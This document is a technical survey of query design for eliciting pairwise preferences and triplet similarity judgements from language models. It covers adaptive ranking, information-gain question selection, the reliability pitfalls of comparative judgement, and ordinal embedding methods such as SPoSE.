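The three invented essays from the section on scales, with ten comparisons per pair, show how the two factors trade off. The variance of the estimated gap is 0.37 for A and B, 0.45 for B and C, and 0.56 for A and C. Another comparison of A with B would add 0.055 bits of information, one of B with C 0.050, and one of A with C only 0.035. Under D-optimal design, the next comparison is therefore A with B, even though the gap between A and C is the least certain. A researcher who rotated through the three pairs would lose little, but the loss can be much larger with hundreds of items, where most pairs are lopsided.

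Choosing the best comparison requires knowing the win rates, which the comparisons are meant to estimate. An adaptive method therefore has to rely on its current estimates. These are poor at the start, so it makes sense to begin with random pairs.

### How few comparisons a ranking needs

Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number needed to rank a set of items. Comparing every pair of 100 items takes 4,950 queries, while merge sort, which Liu and colleagues used to rank texts, needs at most 573. The items have 100! possible orders, and $\log_2(100!)$ is about 525. Since each answer contains at most one bit, no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 525 answers, even if the respondent never makes a mistake.

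Sorting needs so few comparisons because it never compares A with C once A has beaten B and B has beaten C. A single wrong answer can therefore misplace many items, with no later comparison to reveal the mistake. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) argues that because language models' choices are not always transitive, the number of comparisons needed to sort $n$ texts grows as $n^2$, not $n\log n$. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes a compromise from earlier work, a fixed number of passes of bubble sort, which compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The number of comparisons then grows only in proportion to $n$, but a few passes settle only the top few places.

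Jamieson and Nowak (2011) showed in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that a ranking can take far fewer than 525 answers if the items are related in a simple way. They assume that each item is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, that the researcher knows where the points are, and that the respondent ranks items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Their example is an optician who finds the right lenses out of millions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions, presumably because the optician understands how prescriptions are related.

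In a plane, an answer that favours A over B places the ideal point on A's side of the line halfway between them. The lines for all pairs of 100 items divide the plane into 12,092,026 regions, each corresponding to one possible ranking, so the lower bound falls from 525 answers to 24. In $d$ dimensions, the number of possible rankings of $n$ items grows like $n^{2d}$, so the bound grows in proportion to $d\log n$.

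Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds items in random order. It requests a comparison between a new item and an earlier one only if previous answers don't already determine the result. Once $k$ items are ranked, the region that could contain the ideal point is so small that the chance of needing any given comparison is on the order of $1/k^2$. In simulations with 100 items and 1 to 100 dimensions, the number of queries never exceeded twice the lower bound.

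Random questions do badly by comparison. In a plane, a random half of the 4,950 pairs would determine the exact ranking with a probability of at most 25%. This standard is strict, because a ranking fails if even one pair of neighbours is undecided. A researcher who can tolerate a few undecided pairs would lose much less by choosing questions at random.

The results also weaken when the answers contain errors. If a respondent's mistakes vary between repetitions, the algorithm can repeat each question and take a majority vote. If the respondent always gives the same wrong answer, as a language model does when it runs at a temperature of zero, repetition doesn't help. In that case, Jamieson and Nowak compare $i$ and $j$ indirectly, by asking how each compares with other items that may lie between them. They tested this on human similarity judgements of 100 audio signals. In two dimensions, the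 algorithm used 14.5% of the possible comparisons and disagreed with 31% of the human answers. The two-dimensional map they had built from all the data also disagreed with 23%, so most of the error came from the assumed structure and the inconsistency of the answers.

Adaptive questions can also help without any such structure, particularly if the researcher only wants the top $k$ items. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) considers each item's average win rate, $\tau$, against a random opponent. With random pairs, the number of comparisons required is on the order of

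$$\frac{n\log n}{(\tau_k - \tau_{k+1})^2}$$

If the win rates are evenly spaced, the gap at the boundary shrinks like $1/n$, so the total number of comparisons grows roughly as $n^3$. An adaptive method needs only about $n^2$, because it soon stops comparing items far from the boundary.

### Why two identical options can look like the best question

Robotics researchers developed many of the methods for choosing comparisons, because people have limited patience for answering questions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how people would like an autonomous car to drive. Their method assigns a weight to each reward function in a continuous range, where each function represents different priorities. Every answer lowers the weight of the reward functions under which that answer was unlikely. The method selects the question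 expected to remove the most weight, a criterion called volume removal. In their driving experiments, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

Suppose that answer $q$ has an overall probability of $\bar{P}_q$, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible. That answer would remove a share $1 - \bar{P}_q$ of the total weight. The expected removal is therefore

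$$V = \sum_q \bar{P}_q\,(1 - \bar{P}_q) = 1 - \sum_q \bar{P}_q^2$$

With $K$ options, $V$ cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$, and it reaches this maximum whenever all the answers are equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that two identical options always meet this condition. A person who sees the same trajectory twice can only pick at random, so each answer has a probability of one half under every reward function. Half the total weight disappears, but every reward function loses the same half, and their relative weights don't change. The person has taught the robot nothing, yet no other question scores higher. (The proof in the paper squares the probabilities before averaging them over reward functions, while its own sampling formula averages first. The conclusion holds either way.)

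Volume removal has the same fault as maximum entropy sampling, because it scores a question only by how predictable the answer is. It gives the known coin flip and the pair with a rate of 0.9 or 0.1 the same score, 0.5, although their information gains are 0 and 0.53 bits. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on a lower-scoring one. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. If the aim were to find out how fast a robot should move, and any speed up to 10 metres per second were possible, someone would have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

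They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead, a measure that ranks questions with identical options lowest. In simulations and a study with a real robot, the robot learned faster and people found the questions easier. A later study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), gave each participant 15 questions chosen by each method. Learning was again faster with information gain, and in simulations this was because there were fewer wrong answers, especially early on. A language model's answers to hard questions are also noisier, even though it doesn't get tired of them.

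Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. The researcher sets the minimum expected gain, in bits, that justifies a query, and stops once no remaining query reaches it. With a minimum of 0.02 bits, the researcher would keep comparing the three essays, because comparing A with B has an expected gain of 0.055 bits. How well the rule works depends on the minimum the researcher chooses.

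How much a question teaches also depends on the assumed model of choice. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that active learning can be less effective when this model doesn't match the respondent's real preferences. Random pairs are safer because they are likely to include some on which the assumed model fails.

### The edge-sampling algorithm in *Utility Engineering*

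Mazeika and colleagues used a simpler adaptive method to compare their 500 described outcomes. They treat outcomes as points in a graph and each compared pair as an edge, hence the name edge sampling. Appendix B of their paper gives the procedure:

1. Draw a random graph in which every outcome has the same number of edges, $d$. Ask the language model about each of these pairs and fit a Thurstone model to the answers.
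2. List all the pairs that the language model has not yet compared. For each, calculate the difference between the two fitted means and the total number of comparisons in which the two outcomes have appeared.
3. Keep the pairs that are in the lowest $P$ per cent for the difference and also in the lowest $Q$ per cent for the total. If too few pairs qualify, raise both limits.
4. Take a random batch from those that remain, and fill any shortfall with random pairs.
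5. Ask about the new pairs, refit the Thurstone model, and return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The two conditions in step 3 roughly correspond to the two factors in D-optimal design. A small difference between means suggests an even match, which makes $p(1-p)$ large. An outcome that has appeared in few comparisons usually has an uncertain score, which makes $v$ large. The approximation is crude because it ignores the fitted variances, which also affect how even a match is. But the method is easy to program, and the random choice in step 4 prevents each batch from concentrating on a few nearly identical questions.

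Mazeika and colleagues state that edge sampling is more accurate than random pairs for the same number of queries. They give no figure for the improvement in the appendix, so readers cannot tell whether the method halves the number of queries needed or reduces it by only a few per cent.

As an optional last step, the researcher can take the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs that the language model never compared, add them to the data as "pseudolabels", and fit the model again. These labels have zero information gain because they follow from answers the researcher already has, but they could make the final scores look better supported than they are.

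### Asking about every pair

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used nearly the same question but asked it about every possible pair. A panel of experts had settled on 48 principles for AI in teaching, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. The 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each pair ten times at a temperature of 1, five times in each order, which took 102,960 calls.

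If only the ranking mattered, making this many calls would be very wasteful. A ranking of 144 items contains about 830 bits, so sorting them takes at least about 830 answers, and the study made more than 120 times as many calls. Many of the answers were probably easy to predict. For example, 2,304 of the pairs compare a scenario that follows one of the principles with a scenario that contradicts one, and these pairs alone took 23,040 calls.

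The advantage of the complete design is that it allows a thorough test of whether the choices are consistent. The 144 scenarios form 487,344 groups of three, and Autenrieth could check any of them for circular preferences. A random tenth of the pairs would include all three comparisons for only about 490 of those groups. Edge sampling would also distort the test, because it selects close pairs, where circular preferences are most likely.

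The ten repeats are harder to justify. With ten repeats, a choice rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16, which is too large for us to learn much about an individual pair, while each scenario's score already uses 1,430 answers. Making one call for each order of a pair would have cut the total to 20,592 calls and still covered every group of three, but the direction of close choices would have been less certain.

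### Costs that are specific to language models

Repeating a question teaches less than asking it the first time, even when the answers vary. For the invented pair whose choice rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, the first answer gives 0.53 bits of information and the second only 0.21, so a researcher would learn more from a new pair of the same kind. If the two possible rates are 0.99 and 0.01, the first answer gives 0.92 bits, and all later answers together can add at most 0.08. At a temperature of zero, repeats should add nothing.

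Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries. *LCES* (2025), a method for scoring essays, compares every selected pair in both orders and records a tie if the answers conflict. An alternative is to present each pair in one randomly chosen order, which covers twice as many pairs with the same number of queries, and to estimate the average effect of position along with the scores. But the size of the position effect may differ from pair to pair, and the average would not correct for that.

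Comparisons can reveal position bias, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that they contain no information about bias towards length. Suppose that each text has a quality $\theta$ and a length $x$, and that a judge compares texts by $\theta + cx$, where $c$ is its bias towards length. The comparisons determine the sum but not how much of it is quality. In data from 15 language models acting as judges, the likelihood was exactly flat across values of $c$, and it stayed flat with 26 times as many comparisons. Any "debiased" score calculated from the comparisons alone therefore depends on the researcher's prior assumption about $c$. To estimate $c$, the researcher needs other evidence, such as human labels or pairs of texts that differ only in length.

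Different wordings of a question can also change the answers, as Buchanan and Foster found with choices between investments. Repeats of one wording do not average this effect out. If a researcher uses $W$ wordings with $R$ repeats each, the variance of the estimated choice rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeats. In an invented example, the average choice rate is 0.7 and the rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.1. A hundred repeats of one wording give a standard error of 0.11. Ten repeats of ten wordings cost the same and give 0.055.

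Adaptive methods also take longer, because each question depends on the previous answers. If a reply takes two seconds, 10,000 queries asked one after another take more than five hours, whereas 20 batches of 500 simultaneous queries take less than a minute, plus the time for refitting. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) develops approximations for choosing whole batches of questions. A batch is somewhat less efficient per query, because the answers to its first questions can't be used to choose its last ones, but this seems a small drawback for most work with language models. Putting several comparisons into one prompt would save more money, but the answers may then influence each other.

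### Tests with language models as judges

Several recent papers have looked for ways to reduce the number of comparisons needed when a language model is the judge. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) compared ways of selecting the next pair and got the best results using the probability of reordering, the chance that two items are in the wrong order in the current ranking. This criterion ignores uncertainty about how far apart items are, so it suits researchers who only want the order. The paper's main stated weakness is that its uncertainty estimates come from an approximation that may be inaccurate.

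Simpler designs can also avoid many comparisons. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical with hundreds of exam questions. It cites earlier evidence that counting wins and fitting a Bradley–Terry model give almost the same ranking when every pair is available, but that Bradley–Terry is slightly better when many pairs are missing. This is plausible because the model accounts for which other items each item was compared with.

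Another simple design compares every item with one fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked 22 chatbots on 750 prompts. Comparing all pairs took 173,250 judgements for each judge, and comparing each chatbot with a single anchor took 16,500. The paper recommends a mediocre anchor, and Fisher information suggests why. If two chatbots each beat a weak anchor 95% of the time, measuring the gap between them takes about five times as many comparisons as with an anchor that they beat half the time.

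Information gain can also help decide what to ask human experts. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the best language model for a task with as few reference answers as possible. The method requests a reference answer to the prompt on which the leading candidates' outputs differ most, and it needs only the text of those outputs. On all 23 datasets tested, it required fewer reference answers than the best alternative, by up to 81.8%. Measuring one model's judgements is a different problem, but the same principle of looking for disagreement applies.

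Random pairs are nevertheless a strong baseline. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms that choose which agents to test and on which tasks. Elo ratings with randomly chosen agents and tasks were consistently good at reducing ranking errors, although a newer rating method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did significantly better on data from Atari games. The agents in these tests received scores from games and simulations, so the result may not carry over to language models that compare texts. It is still a reason to test any claim that adaptive pairing is efficient against random pairs, using the same number of comparisons.

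### Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

Examiners in schools also mark essays by pairwise comparison, a practice known as comparative judgement. The adaptive version pairs essays with similar estimated scores. Early studies of it reported reliabilities as high as 0.97, often higher than conventional marking achieves. The usual coefficient, scale separation reliability, is

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2}$$

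where $S^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. It is meant to show what share of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays.

Adaptive pairing can inflate this coefficient by preserving lucky results. In an invented example, all the essays are equally good and judges choose at random. After a few rounds, the essays that happen to be ahead have won 80% of their comparisons with those that are behind, which implies a gap of 1.39 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If later rounds compare the two groups as many times again, the new results will split evenly, so the overall rate will fall to 65% and the gap to 0.62. But an adaptive schedule mostly pairs essays within each group, so few new comparisons correct the false gap. Meanwhile, the added judgements shrink the standard errors, and the coefficient rises even though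 the essays don't differ in quality.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts how Tom Bramley used simulations to argue that the published reliabilities were too high for this reason. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) examines how large the effect is. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) adds that Swiss tournaments, which pair competitors with similar records, can also increase the bias dramatically, and that current statistical corrections do not remove it. In response to these concerns, the company Digital Assess made its scheduling less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive schedule.

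Besides using less adaptivity, researchers can measure reliability with split-halves, the main alternative to scale separation. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, examines this method. Researchers divide the judges into two groups, fit a scale to each group's choices and correlate the two scales. This works best if the pairing for one group doesn't depend on the other's answers, since a shared adaptive schedule could carry the same chance results into both halves. With a single language model as the judge, a high correlation would show only that the model answers consistently, because both halves share its biases.

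For language models, a better check is to test the scale on random pairs that the researcher did not use to choose questions or fit the scores. If the scale predicts 90% of the choices on 500 such pairs, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points. The pairs have to be random because an adaptive method mostly selects close calls, on which even an accurate scale would predict little better than chance.

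## What triplet queries reveal about similarity

Latent scores arrange items along a line, which is enough to predict reasonably consistent preferences. Similarity usually needs more dimensions. Take a grape, a marble, a watermelon and a beach ball. Suppose a language model judges objects to be more alike if they share a size or a kind than if they share neither. The grape should then be closer to the marble, which is also small, and to the watermelon, which is also a fruit, than to the beach ball. Each of the other objects should likewise be farthest from the one that shares neither its size nor its kind.

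No arrangement on a line meets all these conditions. The two objects at the ends are further apart than any other two, so they must be opposites, such as the grape and the beach ball. The marble and the watermelon then lie between them and are also opposites, so the marble should be further from the watermelon than from either end. But the watermelon lies between the marble and one of the ends, which puts that end further from the marble than the watermelon is. The four objects do fit on a flat surface, at the corners of a square, with size varying in one direction and kind in the other.

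### What a single answer contains

An anchored answer gives one inequality, such as $d(a,b) < d(a,c)$, and an odd-one-out answer gives two. Of the six possible orders of the three distances, an anchored answer rules out three and an odd-one-out answer rules out four. An anchored query has two possible answers, so it yields at most 1 bit of information. An odd-one-out query has three, so it yields at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Both yield less when answers are predictable or noisy.

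Asking about more items at once can give more information than the one bit available from a triplet. Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, asked people to rank several items by their similarity to one "head" item. A set of $k$ items, including the head, has $(k-1)!$ possible rankings, so ranking three items against a head can give up to 2.58 bits, and ranking four up to 4.58. The number of possible questions also grows. With 128 items, there are about a million anchored triplets and 1.3 billion sets of five with a head.

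Canal and colleagues looked among the many possible sets for the one with the highest expected information gain. They calculated the gain in the form that Houlsby and colleagues had used. With four items to rank, this avoids 24 separate updates, one for each possible ranking.

Canal and colleagues also use larger sets because they provide context. In an invented example, people are asked whether a tennis ball is more like a lime or a racket. Either answer is reasonable, because the ball is similar to the lime in size and colour and to the racket in what it is used for. Adding a shuttlecock suggests that use is what matters. In tests with simulated and human answers, larger sets gave better results than triplets, even after the researchers corrected for set size. People also answered the larger sets more consistently, without taking excessively longer.

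The benefit may not carry over to language models. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced a third answer, the models sometimes reversed their order of the other two. Canal and colleagues fitted their map by splitting each ranking into triplets of neighbouring items, which treats a choice made among four items as if the model had seen only two.

### From triplets to a map

Ordinal embedding places items as points in a space so that the distances between them reproduce as many answers as possible. Because answers vary, most methods also need a formula for the probability of each answer. Tamuz and colleagues proposed the crowd-kernel model, in which the probability of judging $a$ more similar to $b$ than to $c$ is

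$$P(b \text{ over } c \mid a) = \frac{\mu + \delta_{ac}}{2\mu + \delta_{ab} + \delta_{ac}}$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is the squared distance between $a$ and $b$, and $\mu$ is a small positive constant. Ignoring $\mu$, an option at distance 1 beats one at distance 2 with probability 4/5, and so does an option at distance 10 against one at distance 20. Distances of 10 and 11 give only 0.55. Tamuz and colleagues chose this form because human perception often depends on ratios in the same way.

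For a fixed anchor, the formula is a Bradley–Terry model in which each option has strength $1/(\mu + \delta)$. A set of 128 items therefore has 128 preference scales, one for each anchor, with 16,256 strengths in total. An embedding in 30 dimensions determines all of them with only 3,840 coordinates, which allows it to predict answers to questions that nobody has asked.

The constant $\mu$ keeps every predicted probability above 0 and below 1. If $\mu$ is 0.05, the model predicts that an option identical to the anchor will still lose about 5% of the time to one at a squared distance of 1 from the anchor. If $\mu$ were 0, the whole map could also shrink or expand during fitting without changing any prediction. Tamuz and colleagues therefore added $\mu$ and fixed every point at a distance of 1 from the origin.

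The fit minimizes the log-loss, the average of $-\ln P$ over the answers the model gave. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and a map that assigns each of those answers a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22. The algorithm starts from random positions and repeatedly moves the points a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a model judged a lion more similar to a tiger than to a car, the step pulls the lion and tiger together and pushes the lion and car apart.

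This process can get stuck in an arrangement that isn't the best but that no small step improves. Tamuz and colleagues proved that a version handling one answer at a time avoids this problem if the answers follow their model. A researcher can also repeat the fit from several random starts and keep the best result.

The choice of formula matters more when an algorithm also uses it to select questions. Tamuz and colleagues tried a logistic formula that fitted the answers well but selected poor triplets. They give the example of a person whose hair length is either $x$ or $x+1$. The logistic version would compare that person with a bald person and someone with hair of length $2x+1$, whereas the crowd-kernel version would ideally choose people with hair of length $x$ and $x+1$.

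One test used images of the 26 lower-case letters, with questions such as whether *e* is more like *i* or *p*. The resulting map captured the distinction between vowels and consonants, although nobody had mentioned it. Yet two people gave the same answer to a random triplet only 58% of the time. If all triplets were equally clear, that rate would mean people split 70–30 on each one, and even a perfect map would predict only 70% of single answers.

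### Checking and comparing maps

A map can have a low loss on the answers used to fit it without capturing any real similarity between the items. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) fitted a map to a million triplets about 4,000 items, with every answer chosen at random. Given enough dimensions, the map reproduced all million answers, even though they contained no information about similarity.

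The usual safeguard is held-out accuracy. The researcher sets aside some triplets, often 20%, fits the map to the rest, and counts how many of the held-out answers the map predicts correctly. If the answers were random, it would predict about half.

In *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026) asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family which of two medical studies was more similar to a third. They used 1,160 answers to place 58 studies on a two-dimensional map. The map was inconsistent with fewer than 10% of the answers used to build it, but it would probably be less accurate on new triplets. When they repeated the analysis with different subsets of triplets, the overall arrangement of the studies stayed similar.

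Triplet answers leave some features of a map undetermined, even when its held-out accuracy is excellent. Rotating or reflecting all the points changes no distance, so the axes have no meaning of their own. Shifting the points also leaves every distance unchanged. Rescaling them changes the distances but preserves their order and ratios, so it makes no difference if only those matter. Two maps can therefore look different but fit any set of answers equally well.

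To compare maps, researchers usually apply a Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one map to match the other as closely as possible. The result is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining squared distance between matching points}}{\text{total squared variation in the reference map}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match.

### How many triplets a map needs

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016), derived error bounds for a limited number of items and answers. Earlier theory had shown only that methods find the right map as the number of items grows without limit. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, summarise the result for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions and a random set of $|S|$ triplets. Up to constants and smaller factors, the avoidable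 error in predicting new answers is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,n \log n}{|S|}}$$

On the order of $d\,n\log n$ triplets are therefore enough, and no method can succeed with a number of smaller order. Jamieson and Nowak's ranking results suggest a rough explanation. Locating one item among $n$ others in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $d\log n$ answers, and there are $n$ items to locate.

For 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, $128 \times 30 \times \log_2 128$ gives 26,880 queries, which Studdiford and colleagues round to 26,900 in their study of 77 open-weight models. That is roughly 8% of the 341,376 possible sets of three concepts. The figure is only a guide because the theory doesn't specify the constant factor. Natural logarithms, for example, would give about 18,600.

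The table applies the formula with base-2 logarithms to four studies that built maps from language models' answers.

| Study | Items | Dimensions | $d\,n\log_2 n$ | Answers collected per map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studdiford and colleagues, 77 models | 128 | 30 | 26,880 | 35,000 | 1.3 |
| Studdiford and colleagues, steering | 46 | 2 | 508 | 2,500 | 4.9 |
| Panagiotopoulou and colleagues | 58 | 2 | 680 | 1,160 | 1.7 |
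| Du and colleagues | 1,854 | 66 | 1.33 million | 4.7 million | 3.5 |

The study of 77 models exceeded the guideline by the smallest margin. It held out 20% of the answers, which left 28,000 for each fit, barely more than the guideline. The comparison with the guideline is less exact for Du and colleagues, who used odd-one-out queries and a different kind of map.

### Which models agree with people

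Studdiford and colleagues compared the map from each of their 77 models with a human map built from 4.7 million odd-one-out answers by 12,340 people. They looked for properties of the models that predicted a higher $R^2$. Many of these properties are correlated, since larger models tend to be wider and to have more training data, so they also fitted a regression that included all the properties at once.

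Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people, with a coefficient of 0.13. The width of the network's layers and the maximum length of text it could process had coefficients of 0.04 to 0.05. The number of parameters correlated with agreement on its own ($r = 0.45$) but was not a significant predictor once the regression included the other properties. Models trained on images as well as text agreed slightly less with people, other things being equal, although the study included few of them. The abstract also lists the size of the attention heads (components that relate words to each other) among the strongest predictors, but the full regression found no significant effect.

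The obvious explanation is that instruction tuning makes a model's concepts more like ours. Another is that a model without such tuning is worse at answering questions of any kind, so more of its replies may be random. Random replies add noise to the map and lower its $R^2$, even if the model's knowledge of the concepts is unchanged. Held-out accuracy for each model would help to separate the two explanations.

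FastText, an older and much smaller system that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, gives some support to the second explanation. It agreed with people notably well, and its map came directly from those numbers, so mistakes in answering questions could not lower its score. Several open-weight models also matched the human map better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower benchmark scores, so general ability alone does not explain agreement.

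Agreement also varied between concepts. It was higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and lower for words with several meanings. Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis with 213 words for emotions and again found that instruction tuning predicted agreement.

### When a map has too few dimensions

Studdiford and colleagues chose 30 dimensions because that was enough to capture over 95% of the variation in the human map, but a model's answers might need more. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that a map with slightly too few dimensions can lose more than just the least important distinctions.

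Points placed at random on a line agree with half of all triplets on average. The theorem states that for any $D$ of at least 240 and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some set of triplets fits perfectly in $D$ dimensions, but every map with at most $cD$ dimensions satisfies at most a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ of them, where $c < 1$ is a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this is little better than random placement.

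The proof has two halves, both using triplets with random answers. In the first, the number of triplets is only a small multiple of $Dn$, so the answers are sparse enough that they almost certainly contain no contradictions, such as $d(a,b) < d(a,c) < d(b,c) < d(a,b)$. Some map in $n$ dimensions therefore satisfies them all, and an earlier theorem about sparse graphs reduces the number of dimensions to $D$. In the second, the number of triplets is large compared with $dn/\varepsilon^2$. A map in $d$ dimensions has only $dn$ coordinates to adjust, so no choice of coordinates can match many more than half of the answers.

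The theorem has limited implications for real judgements because the answers in its proof have no main dimensions that a smaller map could keep, whereas human and model judgements of similarity usually do. The construction also needs far more than $D^2$ items, which means at least tens of thousands, while the studies in the table used 46 to 1,854. In a simulation with 1,000 points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a map with about 5% of the true dimensions was still roughly 72% accurate.

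Arvanitakis and colleagues also proved a limit on computation, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely studied but unproven claim about hard problems. Even if placing the items on a line could satisfy nearly all of a set of triplets, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a map, in any number of dimensions, that satisfies noticeably more than 50% of them. This is again a worst-case result, and ordinary fitting often works well, but a poor fit doesn't prove that no good map exists.

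It is safer to fit maps with different numbers of dimensions and see where held-out accuracy stops improving. If accuracy is still rising at 30 dimensions, the 30-dimensional map leaves out some of the information in the answers, and its agreement with a human map applies only to the information it captures.

### Dimensions that have a meaning

Because the axes of an ordinary ordinal embedding are arbitrary, a researcher can't look at one and call it "animal" or "food". Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), the method that Du and colleagues used, is designed to avoid this. Each object has a list of weights, none of them negative, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, $x_i \cdot x_j$. The probability that object $k$ is the odd one out among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

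$$P(k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

In an invented example with dimensions for animals, food and metal, a cow has weights (2, 1, 0), a carrot (0, 2, 0) and a spoon (0, 0.5, 2). The dot products are 2 for cow and carrot, 1 for carrot and spoon, and 0.5 for cow and spoon. The spoon is therefore the odd one out with probability 0.63, the cow with 0.23 and the carrot with 0.14.

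The fit minimizes the usual log-loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This penalty and the requirement that weights be non-negative give the axes a meaning. Rotating the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees leaves their dot product unchanged but gives them the coordinates (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). This makes one weight negative and raises the sum of the weights' absolute values from 2 to 2.83.

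SPoSE also differs from a distance-based map because two objects become more alike when both have a property, but not when both lack it. The size of its weights partly reflects how consistently the respondent answers, since doubling every weight quadruples the dot products and makes the predicted answers more decisive.

Du and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) fitted this model to 4.7 million answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They kept 66 dimensions to match an existing human map of the same objects. The table shows how well each map predicted held-out answers. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy possible given the inconsistency in the answers, and random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

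| Respondent | Held-out accuracy | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling | Share of the gap between guessing and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 86% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95% | 91% |

Du and colleagues report the share of the ceiling, which makes the maps look better than they are because guessing alone would reach about half of it. On the stricter measure in the last column, the maps capture about three quarters of what is predictable in the models' answers and nine tenths in people's. The 66 dimensions therefore miss something systematic in the models' choices, which might be further properties of the objects or something unrelated to similarity, such as the order in which the objects are presented. McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*,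 found that GPT-3.5's choices depended strongly on this order, so they presented each triplet in several orders to compensate.

Most dimensions, such as animals, food or vehicles, were easy to name from the objects with the highest weights. Each model had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. The models tended to divide objects into finer categories, with separate dimensions for vegetables and for frozen treats. The human map had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked.

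The missing colours are weak evidence about language models in general. People saw photographs, whereas GPT-3.5 was given only the objects' names and short descriptions. Gemini was given images and still had no dimension for red or black, but both models date from 2023. The dimensions are also somewhat uncertain. When Du and colleagues repeated the fit from 20 random starts, 37 of GPT-3.5's dimensions recurred almost unchanged, with an average correlation above 0.90, but some of the others matched only loosely across runs.

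Similar dimensions also don't make a model's answers interchangeable with people's. McKnight and Fyshe fitted a SPoSE map to GPT-3.5's answers, after collecting about 4.4 million replies for 722 dollars. Over half of the map's labelled dimensions correlated above 0.5 with a human dimension of similar meaning, but the similarities between objects in the GPT-3.5 and human maps correlated at only 0.42. Adding GPT-3.5's answers to human answers made the combined map less like a separate human map at every proportion they tested.

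### "Similar" in what respect

When asked, people can judge how similar objects are in size or in kind. The steering study by Studdiford and colleagues tested whether language models can too, using 46 roughly spherical objects. There were 21 fruits and vegetables and 25 human-made objects, with a similar range of sizes in both groups.

The researchers asked which of two objects was more similar to the anchor, using one prompt that specified kind, another that specified size, and a neutral prompt that named no attribute. They built a two-dimensional map from each set of answers and compared it with maps made from the answers of people who had judged either kind or size. The table gives the correlations after Procrustes analysis.

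| Model | Neutral prompt, human kind map | Neutral prompt, human size map | Kind prompt, human kind map | Size prompt, human size map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

Without specific instructions, all three models tended to judge similarity by kind. Asking about kind therefore changed little, least of all for Qwen. Asking about size brought the larger Gemma model closer to the human size map, but it made almost no difference to the smaller Gemma model and moved Qwen further away.

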